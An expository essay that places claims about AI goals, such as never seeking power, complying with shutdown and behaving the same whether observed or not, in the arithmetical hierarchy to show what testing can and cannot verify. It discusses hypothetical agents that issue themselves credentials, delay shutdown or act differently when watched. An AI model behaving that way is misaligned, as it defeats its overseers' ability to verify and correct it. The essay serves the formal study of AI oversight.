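# Quantifiers in claims about AI goals: unbounded inputs, unbounded time and what can be verified

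## What does it mean to say that a system will never do something, whatever the input?

A goal claim is a statement about what an AI system pursues or avoids, such as that it tries to finish its task or that it never seeks power. Anyone who wants to test or prove such a claim must first restate it in terms of behaviour, and the restatement nearly always contains a word like "never", "always" or "eventually". These words cover infinitely many cases, because there is no limit on how long a prompt can be or how long a system might keep acting. The arithmetical hierarchy, a scheme from mathematical logic that Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski developed in the 1940s, sorts statements by how they use such words. A claim's place in this hierarchy determines what kind of evidence could settle it.

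### The system as a program

Here, the system is a program that reads tokens (the words and word fragments that language models take as input) and acts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) models an AI agent this way, as a loop. A language model reads a context and requests that a computer run a program. The program's output is added to the end of the context, and the loop repeats until the agent stops.

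Language models usually pick their next token partly at random. Franco and Gershenson handle this by treating the random bits as an extra part of the input. This makes "whatever the input" very strict, because the claim now covers every possible sequence of random bits, and one run that violates it is enough to make it false, however unlikely that run is. Time has to be counted in elementary computing steps, including those of the tools, rather than in rounds, because a program that the agent requests may never finish, and then the round never ends. Messages that arrive while the system runs are easier to handle. If the system reads at most one token per step, then by step t it has read at most t tokens, so whatever it does by then on an endless stream it also does on some finite input.

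"Seeks power" is much too vague to hand to a computer, so put something cruder in its place: the system issues itself a new credential, such as an access key. Write Bad(x, t) for "given input x, the system issues itself a new credential within its first t steps". Anyone can check this by running the system for t steps and looking. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, sets up safety in much the same way, with one forbidden operation and a check that runs for t steps, although he judges each program on a single fixed input. With inputs allowed to vary, the claim is

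∀x ∀t ¬Bad(x, t)

or in words: for all inputs x and all times t, it is not the case that the system has issued itself a credential by time t.

We are assuming for now that "Bad" can be checked at all, which is a large assumption. A system could gain considerable power by flattering an administrator, without ever touching a credential. Franco and Gershenson decline to define danger because they regard it as partly subjective: a program that harms Bob but not Alice may look safe to Alice. They instead suppose that someone has supplied an example of a dangerous program.

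### A toy agent

A small agent can illustrate these ideas. It has a counter that starts at zero and has no upper limit, and a log that starts empty and only grows. At each step the agent reads one token. The token "open" adds one to the counter, and "close" resets it to zero. Once the input runs out, the agent reads blanks, which leave the counter unchanged. After reading each token or blank, the agent acts and records the action as one line in the log. The action is ordinary work unless the counter is at 1,000 or more, in which case the agent issues itself a credential. We can check Bad(x, t) by running the agent on x and reading the first t lines of the log.

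The claim that this agent will never produce a credential, whatever the input, is false, because 1,000 "open" tokens in a row make it produce one. No shorter input does, and there are about 10³⁰¹ shorter inputs, so a tester who tried only those would see only ordinary work. Changing one line of the code so that the counter sticks at 999 would make the claim true, but the two versions would behave identically on every input of fewer than 1,000 tokens.

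### Quantifiers, bounded and unbounded

The expressions "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) are quantifiers. A quantifier is bounded when it ranges over a finite collection fixed in advance, such as all inputs of at most 20 tokens. The toy agent has 2,097,151 such inputs, so a computer can go through all of them one at a time. An unbounded quantifier ranges over an infinite collection, such as all finite inputs or all future steps. The phrase "for all t until the system stops" doesn't fix a finite collection in advance unless somebody already knows that the system stops.

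The never-claim contains two unbounded quantifiers, one over inputs and one over times, yet for the purpose of classification they count as one. To see why, number the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, shorter ones before longer ones. Then give the pair made up of input number i and time t the single number

(i + t)(i + t + 1)/2 + t.

The pairs and numbers match one to one, so "for all i and all t" means the same as "for all k", where k is the number assigned to the pair (i, t). The same method combines any run of neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind into one.

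Renumbering cannot merge two quantifiers of different kinds, and swapping them can turn a true claim into a false one. For every input, there is a time by which the toy agent has read all of it (∀x ∃t). But it is false that there is a single time by which the agent has read all of every input (∃t ∀x), because for any deadline, some inputs are too long to finish by then.

Denying a statement flips its quantifiers, so the denial of the never-claim is ∃x ∃t Bad(x, t), which means that some input leads to a credential at some time.

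### Decidable, confirmable, refutable

These three words describe a yes-or-no question that one can ask about many cases, for instance about every program.

A question is decidable if some procedure always stops and gives the right answer. For example, "Does program p, on input x, issue itself a credential within t steps?" is decidable because we can run p on x for t steps and check.

A question is confirmable (also called "semidecidable" or "computably enumerable") if some procedure eventually confirms every "yes" case and never confirms a "no" case. On a "no" case, the procedure may run forever. Without its time limit, the previous example becomes "does p, on input x, ever issue itself a credential?", which is confirmable by running p on x and waiting. Pérez-Acle compares such a procedure to a smoke alarm, because only its ringing is conclusive. He also proves that a question is confirmable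 exactly when every "yes" case has a finite certificate that a machine can check in finite time. In this example, the certificate is the number of steps after which the credential appears. Checking it may be quick, but the search for it has no time limit.

Conversely, a question is refutable if some procedure eventually identifies every "no" case and never mistakes a "yes" for a "no". The never-claim is refutable. If p can misbehave, a search through the pairs of input and time in the order given above will eventually find a pair where it does. On the original toy agent, the search eventually reaches the 1,000 "open" tokens. On the repaired one, it runs forever and reports nothing, although a person who reads the code can quickly see that the claim is true, so individual cases of a refutable question can still be easy to prove. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upward is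 the sum of two primes, has the same form. One counterexample would disprove it, but checking more even numbers will never prove it.

If a question is both confirmable and refutable, it is decidable, because one can run the two procedures in alternation, one step each, and one of them must eventually produce an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) credits this 1944 observation to the logician Emil Post.

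### The halting problem

The standard example of a question that is confirmable but not decidable is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If the program does stop, running it for long enough will confirm that. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual short proof that no algorithm can decide the question for every program and input.

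Suppose some procedure H could correctly decide whether any program halts on any input. We could then use H to build a program q that takes the text of any program p as its input. q first runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If H returns "yes", q loops forever, and if H returns "no", q stops. When q is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly when H returns "no", so H is wrong about q. The same argument applies to any choice of H, so no procedure decides the halting problem.

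So "this program runs forever" is refutable but not confirmable. If it were also confirmable, the halting problem would be decidable.

Textbooks usually credit the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur there, and that Turing meant his machines to run forever. The argument above appears in a 1952 book by Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit. What Turing did prove is arguably more relevant to claims about AI systems. One of his undecidable problems is whether a program will ever print a given symbol, which has the same form as "will it ever issue itself a credential?". Another is whether a program will go on printing digits forever. That problem is strictly harder than the halting problem, and explaining how much harder requires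 the rest of the hierarchy.

### The levels, and what each one costs

Logicians classify questions by the unbounded quantifiers in front of a condition R that a machine can check in finite time. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one block. A question is Σₙ if it has n alternating blocks beginning with "there exists", and Πₙ if it has n alternating blocks beginning with "for all". Σ₁ questions are exactly the confirmable ones and Π₁ questions exactly the refutable ones, so the never-claim, asked of programs in general, is Π₁. Any statement can also be written at a higher level by adding unnecessary quantifiers, so the informative level is the lowest one at which it can be written.

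Logicians use reductions to show that a question cannot be ranked any lower in difficulty. A reduction from question A to question B is a computable translation that turns each case of A into a case of B with the same answer, so B is at least as hard as A. For example, the halting problem reduces to Turing's printing problem. Given a program p and an input w, write a new program that runs p on w, suppresses everything p prints, and prints "#" if the run ends. The new program prints "#" exactly when p halts on w, so anyone who could decide the printing problem could also decide the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works with credentials in place of "#", so deciding whether a program will never print credentials is also at least as hard as the halting problem.

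A question is complete for a level if it belongs to that level and every other question in the level reduces to it. The halting problem is complete for Σ₁ because any confirmable question has a procedure that halts on exactly the "yes" cases, so asking about a case amounts to asking whether that procedure halts on it. Each level has its own standard examples of complete questions.

| Level | Form | A complete question |
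|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | ∃a R | Does p halt on input w? |
| Π₁ | ∀a R | Does p run forever on input w? |
| Σ₂ | ∃a ∀b R | Does p halt on only finitely many inputs? |
| Π₂ | ∀a ∃b R | Does p halt on every input? |
| Σ₃ | ∃a ∀b ∃c R | Does p fail to halt on only finitely many inputs? |

(The Stanford entry at one point lists halting on infinitely many inputs as the complete Σ₂ question. This is a slip for "finitely many", which the entry itself classifies correctly a little earlier.)

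Waiting can either confirm or refute a level-one claim, but not both. With an extra alternation of quantifiers, as in the Π₂ claim "every request eventually gets a reply", waiting can do neither. A million answered requests do not confirm the claim, because the next one may go unanswered, and a request that has waited a year does not refute it, because the reply may come tomorrow.

An oracle is a hypothetical device that instantly returns the correct answer to any halting question. No such machine can exist, but the idea, which Turing introduced in 1939, is useful for comparing how hard questions are. With an oracle, one could go through the requests in order and look up whether the search for a reply to each ever ends. If some request never gets a reply, this finds it after finitely many lookups, so the question of whether every request gets a reply becomes refutable. Post's theorem generalises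 this. A question is Σₙ₊₁ exactly when it is confirmable with the help of an oracle for a complete Σₙ question, and Πₙ₊₁ exactly when it is refutable with the same help. Programs that use an oracle have their own halting problem, which that oracle cannot settle, so each further alternation of quantifiers requires a stronger oracle, without end. Even with that oracle, the questions at the new level are in general only confirmable or only refutable, as level-one questions are without an oracle.

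Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ₃⁰-Complete*, takes safety verification to mean showing that a program both satisfies some property and terminates on all inputs. Requiring termination adds a "there exists a time", which makes the question Π₂-complete. A claim described as "safety" is therefore not always Π₁. Asking whether any program meets a given specification puts another "there exists" in front, which gives Σ₃. One could eventually find such a program, if one exists, by testing candidates in turn with an oracle for verification.

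Without any oracle, a tester can still succeed in a weaker sense at level one. The tester can guess "safe", keep searching, and change the guess to "unsafe" if a violation turns up. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, though the tester can never be sure that a guess of "safe" is final. The Stanford entry gives Shoenfield's 1959 theorem that procedures of this kind, if allowed any finite number of changes, can eventually settle exactly the questions that a halting oracle could decide. Whether a program halts on every input is not one of those questions, so every such procedure will, for some program, either settle on the wrong answer or keep changing its guess forever.

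## Which level of the arithmetical hierarchy does each kind of goal claim occupy?

The number of alternating blocks of unbounded quantifiers in a goal claim gives an upper bound on its level. Showing that the claim belongs no lower requires a proof that it is complete for that level.

### Never, sometimes, eventually, for good

The claim that the system never seeks power, whatever the input, is Π₁, and its denial, "the system can be led to seek power", is Σ₁. One input and the log of one run are enough to establish the denial.

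Claims about shutdown are harder. Suppose the system reads one token per step. Write Req(x, s) for "token number s of input x asks the system to shut down" and Off(x, t) for "on input x, the system has shut down by step t". The claim that the system always eventually complies is then

∀x ∀s ∃t (Req(x, s) → Off(x, t))

The two "for all"s merge, leaving ∀∃, so the claim is Π₂. Pérez-Acle also classifies the requirement that a program eventually answer every input as Π₂, and proves that this requirement is Π₂-complete.

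A system that shuts down a thousand years after the request satisfies this formula, so the formula is probably not what anyone wants. With a deadline of 100 steps, the claim becomes ∀x ∀s (Req(x, s) → Off(x, s + 100)), which is Π₁. The claim stays Π₁ if the deadline varies from request to request, as long as the deadline is stated and a machine can compute it. If we leave the deadline unspecified and claim only that there is one the system always meets, the claim becomes ∃d ∀x ∀s (Req(x, s) → Off(x, s + d)), which is Σ₂.

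These formulas treat shutdown as permanent. If the system can restart itself, complying must mean shutting down and staying off, which adds "and for all later steps" to the end of the formula. The claim then has the form ∀∃∀, which is Π₃.

"Eventually stops acquiring resources for good" contains the same kind of ending. Write Acq(x, u) for "on input x, the system acquires something at step u". For a given input x, the claim is

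∃t ∀u (u > t → ¬Acq(x, u))

which is Σ₂. The toy agent shows what the formula separates. Given 1,000 "open" tokens and then a "close", it issues itself one credential and does ordinary work from then on. Without the "close", it issues itself a credential at every step forever. In general, a quiet year doesn't confirm that a system has finished acquiring things, and a busy year doesn't refute it.

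To make the claim for every input, we put ∀x in front, which raises it to Π₃. If we instead require a single time t by which the system has finished acquiring things on all inputs, the claim has the form ∃t ∀x ∀u and is Σ₂ again. This is a much stronger requirement, because the system must have finished by step t even on inputs it has barely begun to read.

### Quantifiers that don't count

Under the definition that Kim uses, a formula with only bounded quantifiers is at level zero of the arithmetical hierarchy, so bounded quantifiers don't raise a claim's level. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that for every even n from 4 upward there exist primes p and q such that p + q = n. Neither prime can be larger than n, so once n is fixed there are finitely many pairs, and a machine can try them all. The conjecture is therefore Π₁, although people sometimes put it at Π₂ because it has the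 shape ∀∃.

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. This is also a "for all n there exists t" claim, but nobody knows how to compute from n a limit on how long the sequence might take, so nobody knows how to replace the "there exists" with a bounded search. Pérez-Acle describes a program that misbehaves only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and suggests that the Collatz conjecture would work equally well. It would not work quite as well, because although a program can detect a sequence that loops, it will follow a sequence that grows forever without ever establishing that the conjecture is false.

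The same check applies to goal claims with the word "until" in them. "The system issues itself no credentials until it shuts down, and it does shut down" is

∀x ∃t (Off(x, t) and, for all u < t, no credential at step u)

This seems to have three alternating blocks, but t bounds the last one, so the claim is Π₂.

### Safety and liveness

People who verify software also sort requirements into safety and liveness properties, a distinction that goes back to Leslie Lamport in 1977. A safety property requires that something never happens, so any violation shows up in a finite record. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, so no finite record can rule it out. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, give the example of a system that grants requests for a resource. "No second request arrives before the first is granted" is a safety property,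 and "every request is eventually granted" is a liveness property.

Many requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. The "until" claim above splits into "no credential before shutdown", which is safety, and "shutdown eventually", which is liveness.

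The safety–progress hierarchy is a finer scheme that classifies claims by whether something good has to happen at every step (safety), at least once (guarantee), infinitely often (response), or at every step from some point on (persistence). If a machine can check each step, then for one run of one program these four classes correspond to Π₁, Σ₁, Π₂ and Σ₂.

Goal claims usually cover every input, which adds a ∀x to the formula. Safety and response formulas already begin with "for all", so their level does not change, but a guarantee rises from Σ₁ to Π₂ and persistence rises from Σ₂ to Π₃. Shutdown looks easy in a demonstration because a single finite input contains finitely many shutdown requests. For that input, "the system eventually complies with all of them" is only Σ₁, and waiting will confirm it if it is true.

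A safety property is guaranteed to be Π₁ only if a machine can recognise violations. For example, the requirement that an agent never launch a program that runs forever is a safety property, because a violation is complete at the moment of launch and nothing that happens later can undo it. But the log shows only which program the agent launched, and no general procedure can tell whether that program will stop. The requirement is therefore Π₂, with the form "for all inputs and all times, if the agent launches a program at that time, there exists a step at which the program stops".

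### The same behaviour, observed or not

Suppose that the system receives a flag h along with its input, where h = 1 means that somebody is observing it and h = 0 means that nobody is. If "behaves the same" means that it takes the same action at every step, the claim is

∀x ∀t (action at step t with h = 0 equals action at step t with h = 1)

which is Π₁. One mismatch refutes it.

We might not care about timing, though. Pérez-Acle's confidentiality requirement concerns a program that reads one secret bit, and asks that the complete sequence of values it publishes be the same for both values of the bit. With the observation flag in place of the secret, write P(h, x, j, a, t) for "with flag h and input x, the system has produced a as its j-th output by step t". The claim becomes

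∀h ∀x ∀j ∀a ∀t ∃u (P(h, x, j, a, t) → P(1−h, x, j, a, u))

In words, if either run produces an output at some position, the other run eventually produces the same output at that position. Since h takes both values, the two sequences must also have the same length. The claim is Π₂, and Pérez-Acle proves that his version is Π₂-complete.

Two runs that disagree at some position still give a finite counterexample, but a missing output may not. If the observed run has produced eleven outputs and the unobserved run only ten, the unobserved run may have stopped for good or may just be slow. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, this was the only kind of error that longer tests never removed. If we require only that the two runs never contradict each other, and allow either to stop producing outputs, the claim drops back to Π₁. This weaker claim is a poor substitute, because it holds for a system that refuses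 to do anything while somebody is watching. The step-by-step version is false of such a system, but it is also false of one that does exactly the same work slightly more slowly under observation.

Claims that compare runs are hyperproperties, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider's term for requirements on the whole set of a system's runs. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, sort these into an "arithmetic hierarchy of hyperproperties". One of their examples is observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that look the same at the start to a user without security clearance keep looking the same to that user. They call it a Π₁-hyperproperty because it begins with "for all runs, for all runs". Another example is noninference, which they call a Π₂-hyperproperty. It requires that for every run there exist a run with no secret activity that looks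 the same to such a user.

These labels can differ from the ordinary arithmetical levels, because Koleini and colleagues count only the quantifiers over entire infinite runs and ignore any "always" or "eventually" in the condition on those runs. For example, "On every run, every request eventually gets a response" is a Π₁-hyperproperty because it has a single quantifier over runs, but whether a program satisfies it is a Π₂ question. Quantifying over infinite runs can also take a question out of the arithmetical hierarchy. Koleini and colleagues write their requirements in a logic called HyperLTL, and *HyperLTL Satisfiability is Σ¹₁-complete, HyperCTL\* Satisfiability is Σ²₁-complete* (2021) shows that deciding whether some set of runs satisfies a given HyperLTL formula is harder than any problem in the arithmetical hierarchy.

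### Claims about probability

Since the never-claim covers every possible sequence of random bits, a developer may prefer to claim only that the probability of misbehaviour is small.

Suppose the system flips at most one fair coin per step. Let pₜ(x) be the probability that, on input x, it misbehaves within t steps. A machine can compute this exactly by running the system on all 2ᵗ sequences of t flips and counting the ones that lead to misbehaviour. As t grows, pₜ(x) can only stay the same or rise, and it approaches p(x), the probability that the system ever misbehaves. So "the probability of ever misbehaving is at most ε" means

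∀t (pₜ(x) ≤ ε)

This is Π₁, and it stays Π₁ if we add "for all x".

It is tempting to write "strictly below ε" as ∀t (pₜ(x) < ε), but that is wrong. Imagine a system that begins by flipping a coin. If it gets heads, it behaves well forever. If it gets tails, it keeps flipping and issues itself a credential the next time tails comes up. After t flips the probability of a credential is 1/2 − 1/2ᵗ, which is below one half for every t, yet the probability of ever getting a credential is exactly one half. To keep the limit below ε, there has to be a gap that never closes:

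∃n ∀t (pₜ(x) ≤ ε − 1/n)

This is Σ₂ for one input and Π₃ for all inputs. Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014), in *Probably Safe or Live*, find the same split with a different method. They extend the definitions of safety and liveness to probabilistic systems and show that "the probability of reaching b by way of a is at most 0.5" is a safety property, while the same claim with "below 0.5" is neither a safety nor a liveness property.

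The two claims differ only when the probability is exactly ε, which nobody is likely to care about. Instead of "below 1 in 1,000", a developer would do better to claim "at most 1 in 1,001", which is Π₁ and implies the original claim.

Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, prove more general results about expected values, which are averages over all of a program's random choices. The quantity averaged must be non-negative, so the running total never falls as more runs finish. They show that "the expected value is greater than q" is complete for Σ₁, "less than q" is complete for Σ₂, and "equal to q" is complete for Π₂. Probabilities are a special case, because the probability of misbehaving is the expected value of a variable that is 1 if the system misbehaves and 0 otherwise. For a count of credentials, "the system issues itself at most three credentials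 on average" is Π₁ and "fewer than three on average" is Σ₂.

Randomness also raises the level of "eventually" claims. For an ordinary program and one input, "it eventually shuts down" is Σ₁. For a program that flips coins, the natural counterpart is "it shuts down with probability 1". If qₜ(x) is the probability of shutdown within t steps, this is ∀n ∃t (qₜ(x) ≥ 1 − 1/n), which is Π₂ even for a single input. Kaminski and Katoen prove that this problem is Π₂-complete, and extending it to all inputs does not raise the level further. Roughly, this is because a program can pick its own input at random, with a positive chance for every input, and it then shuts down with probability 1 exactly when it would do so on each input.

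A program that shuts down with probability 1 may still take infinitely long on average. The standard example is a walker who steps left or right on a coin toss and stops on returning home. The walker returns with probability 1, but the average time to return is infinite. The stronger claim that the expected time to shutdown is finite is Σ₂-complete for one input and Π₃-complete for all inputs.

### Inputs that never end

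So far every input has been finite, followed by blanks. A deployed system might instead receive tokens without end, which changes the analysis of "eventually" but not of the never-claim.

Take the claim "on every endless stream of tokens, the system eventually shuts down". Its "for all" ranges over infinite sequences, of which there are far too many to number 0, 1, 2 and so on, so at first sight the claim does not belong in the arithmetical hierarchy at all. But suppose that the vocabulary is finite. Draw a tree whose branches are the possible streams, and cut each branch at the point where the system shuts down. König's lemma, which *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) states as "Every infinite finitely branching tree has an infinite branch", now applies. If the tree were infinite, it would contain an endless branch, which would be a stream on which the system never shuts down. So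 if the claim is true, the tree is finite, and some depth n exists by which every branch has ended. The claim therefore means

∃n (on every sequence of n tokens, the system shuts down within n steps)

For each n there are finitely many sequences to try, so the inner "every" is bounded and the claim is Σ₁. *A proof theoretic study of abstract termination principles* (2017) gives the same result in general form. When each state has finitely many successors, every run from a state ends if and only if there is a finite tree recording all the runs. Searching for that tree will eventually confirm a true claim. The claim also implies a deadline, n, although none was specified.

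This works only if a machine can list the possible successors. *Index sets for Finite Normal Predicate Logic Programs* (2013) treats trees in which every point has finitely many successors but the tree doesn't come with a list of them. For these trees, "no infinite branch" is only Σ₂, because one can't be sure of having looked at all the successors.

The claim that a system shuts down on all endless streams is Σ₁, while the same claim about all finite inputs is Π₂, because the claim about streams is stronger. A system that shuts down when its input runs out does so on every finite input, but never on an endless stream of "open" tokens. Only systems with a fixed deadline shut down on every endless stream, and a finite search can confirm that a system has one.

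König's lemma also lowers one of the claims about observation. For a randomised system, we might ask that anything it does while observed be something it could also have done unobserved. This says "for every endless sequence of coin flips there exists another endless sequence", so it is a Π₂-hyperproperty. With one flip per step and a step-by-step comparison, though, it is equivalent to "for every n, each of the 2ⁿ observed runs of n steps matches one of the 2ⁿ unobserved runs". That is Π₁. (It ignores how likely the matching runs are.)

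The argument fails if the system receives whole messages with no limit on their length, because each turn then has infinitely many possible continuations. For example, a system might read a number in the first message and shut down after that many further turns. Every conversation would end, but no fixed number of turns would be enough for all of them. Deciding whether "However the conversation goes, the system eventually shuts down" is true then means deciding whether a tree with infinitely many branches at each point has no endless path. *Restricted Chase Termination* (2025) cites the proof that this question is complete for a class called Π¹₁. The superscript 1 indicates a quantifier over infinite sequences rather than numbers. Π¹₁-complete questions lie above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so even an oracle for one of those levels would not settle them. *Positive Almost-Sure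 Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) credits the corresponding result for programs with unlimited choices to Ashok Chandra in 1978 and to Krzysztof Apt and Gordon Plotkin in 1986.

Although a message is a string of tokens, counting messages differs from counting tokens because a user may start a message and never finish it. If we count tokens, the unfinished message is one more stream on which the system must shut down. If we count messages, we assume that every message ends, and that assumption takes the claim out of the arithmetical hierarchy.

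The claim "on every stream, the system eventually stops acquiring resources for good" also falls outside the arithmetical hierarchy, though less obviously. *Restricted Chase Termination* gives a theorem of David Harel about trees in which some points are marked: deciding whether every branch has only finitely many marks is Π¹₁-complete. If the marks are the points where the system acquires something, this is the claim about resources. A finite vocabulary doesn't make the claim simpler, because a stream can still spell out one number after another. A system that acquires something at the end of each number keeps acquiring only if every number ends.

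Chance and an adversary together have a similar effect. Suppose an attacker can delay a shutdown as often as they like, and the system flips a coin at each delay. Heads shuts it down immediately, while tails quadruples the work it must finish before shutting down. If the attacker plans n delays, the chance of getting through all of them is 1/2ⁿ and the remaining work is then proportional to 4ⁿ, so the expected time grows like 2ⁿ. The expected time is finite for each plan, but no single bound covers all plans. An attacker who plans to delay forever does worse, because heads will soon come up. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana prove that "the expected time to termination is finite against every adversary" is Π¹₁-complete, even when the adversary only ever chooses between two options. The claim that one bound on the expected time holds against every adversary is only Σ₂, and "terminates with probability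 1 against every adversary" is Π₂.

### Quantifiers hidden in the definition of power

A machine can check whether a system has issued itself a credential, but more serious definitions of power are harder to check. Alexander Turner and co-authors define power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from its present position if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible goals. This definition involves comparing all possible plans, including plans that never end, and may average over infinitely many goals.

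In a finite, fully known world where later rewards count for less and less, a machine can estimate the value of the best plan as accurately as we like by looking far enough ahead, and it can then estimate the average. If c is the most power we will allow, "The system's power never exceeds c" is Π₁, because a sufficiently accurate estimate will reveal any violation. "The system's power is always strictly below c" is Π₂, because for each moment there must exist an estimate accurate enough to show that the power is below c.

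Without discounting or a finite world, the value of a position for a given goal can be defined as the best chance of ever achieving that goal. Searching through longer and longer plans can only raise the best chance found so far, and nobody can tell how much further it will rise. "Power exceeds c" is then Σ₁, and "power never exceeds c" is again Π₁, which is lower in the hierarchy than one might expect.

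On one reading, a system seeks power if it picks an action that leaves it with more power than doing nothing would have. Let A be its power after the action and B its power after doing nothing, and suppose our estimates of each can only rise. To establish that A is greater than B, we need a number q such that A exceeds q and the estimates of B never rise above q. A search can confirm the first condition but not the second. The claim therefore has the form "there exists a q such that for all...", which makes it Σ₂. "The system never takes an action that increases its power" denies this claim for every input and every time, so it is Π₂, and we can't rely on watching the system to expose a violation.

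Definitions that involve long-run averages are harder to verify. Henzinger and colleagues point out that after any finite record of an endless run, the average response time could still be any value from zero to infinity. A claim such as "the system's long-run average holdings are at most c" means that for every margin there is a time after which the average never exceeds c by more than that margin. This is ∀∃∀, or Π₃, for a single input.

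The level of "never Bad" follows from the level of Bad, because the claim negates Bad and puts "for all" in front. If Bad is Σ₁, the never-claim is still Π₁. If Bad is Π₁ or Σ₂, the never-claim is Π₂, and if Bad is Π₂, it is Π₃. Definitions based on what a system is trying to do, rather than what it does or could do, have no agreed formula, so claims that use them have no level until someone supplies a formula.

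### The claims and their levels

The table gives each claim's level for one given input and for all inputs, assuming, unless stated otherwise, that a machine can check each step. The last three claims cover endless streams or conversations, so they have no separate entry for one input.

| Claim | Quantifiers | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be led to issue itself a credential | ∃x ∃t | Σ₁ | Σ₁ (for some input) |
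| Never issues itself a credential | ∀x ∀t | Π₁ | Π₁ |
| Never launches a program that runs forever | ∀x ∀t ∃u | Π₂ | Π₂ |
| Shuts down within 100 steps of any request | ∀x ∀s | Decidable | Π₁ |
| Always eventually complies with a shutdown request | ∀x ∀s ∃t | Σ₁ | Π₂ |
| Eventually stops acquiring resources for good | ∀x ∃t ∀u | Σ₂ | Π₃ |
| Acts the same observed or not, step by step | ∀x ∀t | Π₁ | Π₁ |
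| Produces the same outputs observed or not, ignoring timing | ∀x ∀t ∃u | Π₂ | Π₂ |
| Could have done unobserved whatever it does observed, step by step | ∀x ∀n | Π₁ | Π₁ |
| Misbehaves with probability at most ε | ∀x ∀t | Π₁ | Π₁ |
| Misbehaves with probability strictly below ε | ∀x ∃n ∀t | Σ₂ | Π₃ |
| Shuts down with probability 1 | ∀x ∀n ∃t | Π₂ | Π₂ |
| Shuts down in finite expected time | ∀x ∃c ∀t | Σ₂ | Π₃ |
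| Never increases its power (best chance of ever achieving a goal, averaged over goals) | ∀x ∀t ∀q ∃u | Π₂ | Π₂ |
| Eventually shuts down on every endless stream, finite vocabulary | ∃n | – | Σ₁ |
| Eventually stops acquiring resources for good on every endless stream | ∀ streams ∃t ∀u | – | Π¹₁ |
| Eventually shuts down in every conversation, messages of any length | ∀ conversations ∃t | – | Π¹₁ |

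## Why can no procedure settle these claims for all systems, and what follows for one system?

The levels in this table concern programs in general, whereas a developer usually cares about one program. Few people dispute the short proof that no procedure can settle the never-claim for every program, but people disagree about what it implies for any single system.

### An agent that misbehaves only if a program halts

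In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) show that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes another program and an input, runs that program on the input in isolation, and harms humans if the run ends. The isolated run does no harm itself, so HaltHarm harms humans exactly when the program inside it halts. A procedure that could always decide whether HaltHarm will harm humans would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

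With credentials in place of harm, this is the same reduction as for Turing's printing problem. The agent ignores the tokens it reads, runs p on w without giving p access to any tools, and issues itself a credential if p halts.

The reduction also shows that "never issues itself a credential" is not confirmable, because "p runs forever on w" isn't. Violations are still confirmable. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper with two rulebooks, one of programs to allow and one of programs to forbid, in which every entry needs a certificate that a machine can check. The rulebook of unsafe programs can be complete, but any rulebook of safe programs that contains no mistakes must omit some safe programs. Using randomness doesn't help, because a random procedure that gave the right verdict on each program with probability at least 2/3 could be turned into a deterministic procedure that was always right.

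### When neither answer is confirmable

Pérez-Acle proves that neither compliance nor failure can be confirmed for "always eventually answers". The proof uses two agents, both built from a program p and an input w.

One agent takes a number n and runs program p on input w for n steps. If p has halted by then, the agent loops forever, and otherwise it answers 0. If p halts at step s, the agent never answers when n is s or more, so it answers every input exactly when p runs forever on w. A procedure that could always confirm compliance for such agents could therefore also confirm that p runs forever, which no procedure can do for every p and w.

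The other agent ignores its input, runs p on w, and answers 0 if the run ends. It answers every input if p halts and no input if p runs forever. This agent fails exactly when p runs forever, so failure isn't confirmable either.

A similar pair of agents covers the claim that a system produces the same outputs whether or not it is observed. The first agent outputs its observation flag only if p halts, so it complies exactly when p runs forever. The second outputs 0 immediately when unobserved, but when observed it outputs 0 only after p halts, so it fails exactly when p runs forever.

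### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that a cleverer definition of misbehaviour would not escape these constructions. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on the function a program computes, meaning which answer, if any, the program gives to each input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can decide which programs have it.

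The proof needs only one more reduction. Let z be a program that never answers, and suppose that z lacks the property. Let g be a program that has it. Given p and w, we can write a program that silently runs p on w and, if that run ends, behaves exactly like g. If p halts on w, the new program computes the same function as g, so it has the property. If p runs forever, the new program never answers, just like z, so it lacks the property. Deciding the property would therefore decide the halting problem. If z has the property, the same argument works with a g that lacks it.

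Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide in general whether a machine is superintelligent either. They state the theorem for any non-trivial property of a machine, which is too broad. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states. Reading the description is enough to check those. The theorem also doesn't cover "answers input 0 within 100 steps", since two programs can compute the same function at different speeds.

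Strictly, Rice's theorem doesn't cover credentials either, because an agent may issue itself one in the middle of a run and then give an ordinary answer. Pérez-Acle proves a version that covers everything an observer can see a program do, and also identifies which properties are confirmable. A property is confirmable exactly when a finite record, covering finitely many inputs, can establish it and a machine can list all the records that would. It follows that a property of a silent program, one that never visibly does anything, is not confirmable if some other program lacks it, because a program that has been silent so far may still act later. The silent program never misbehaves and never answers, so neither "never misbehaves" nor "fails to answer" is confirmable.

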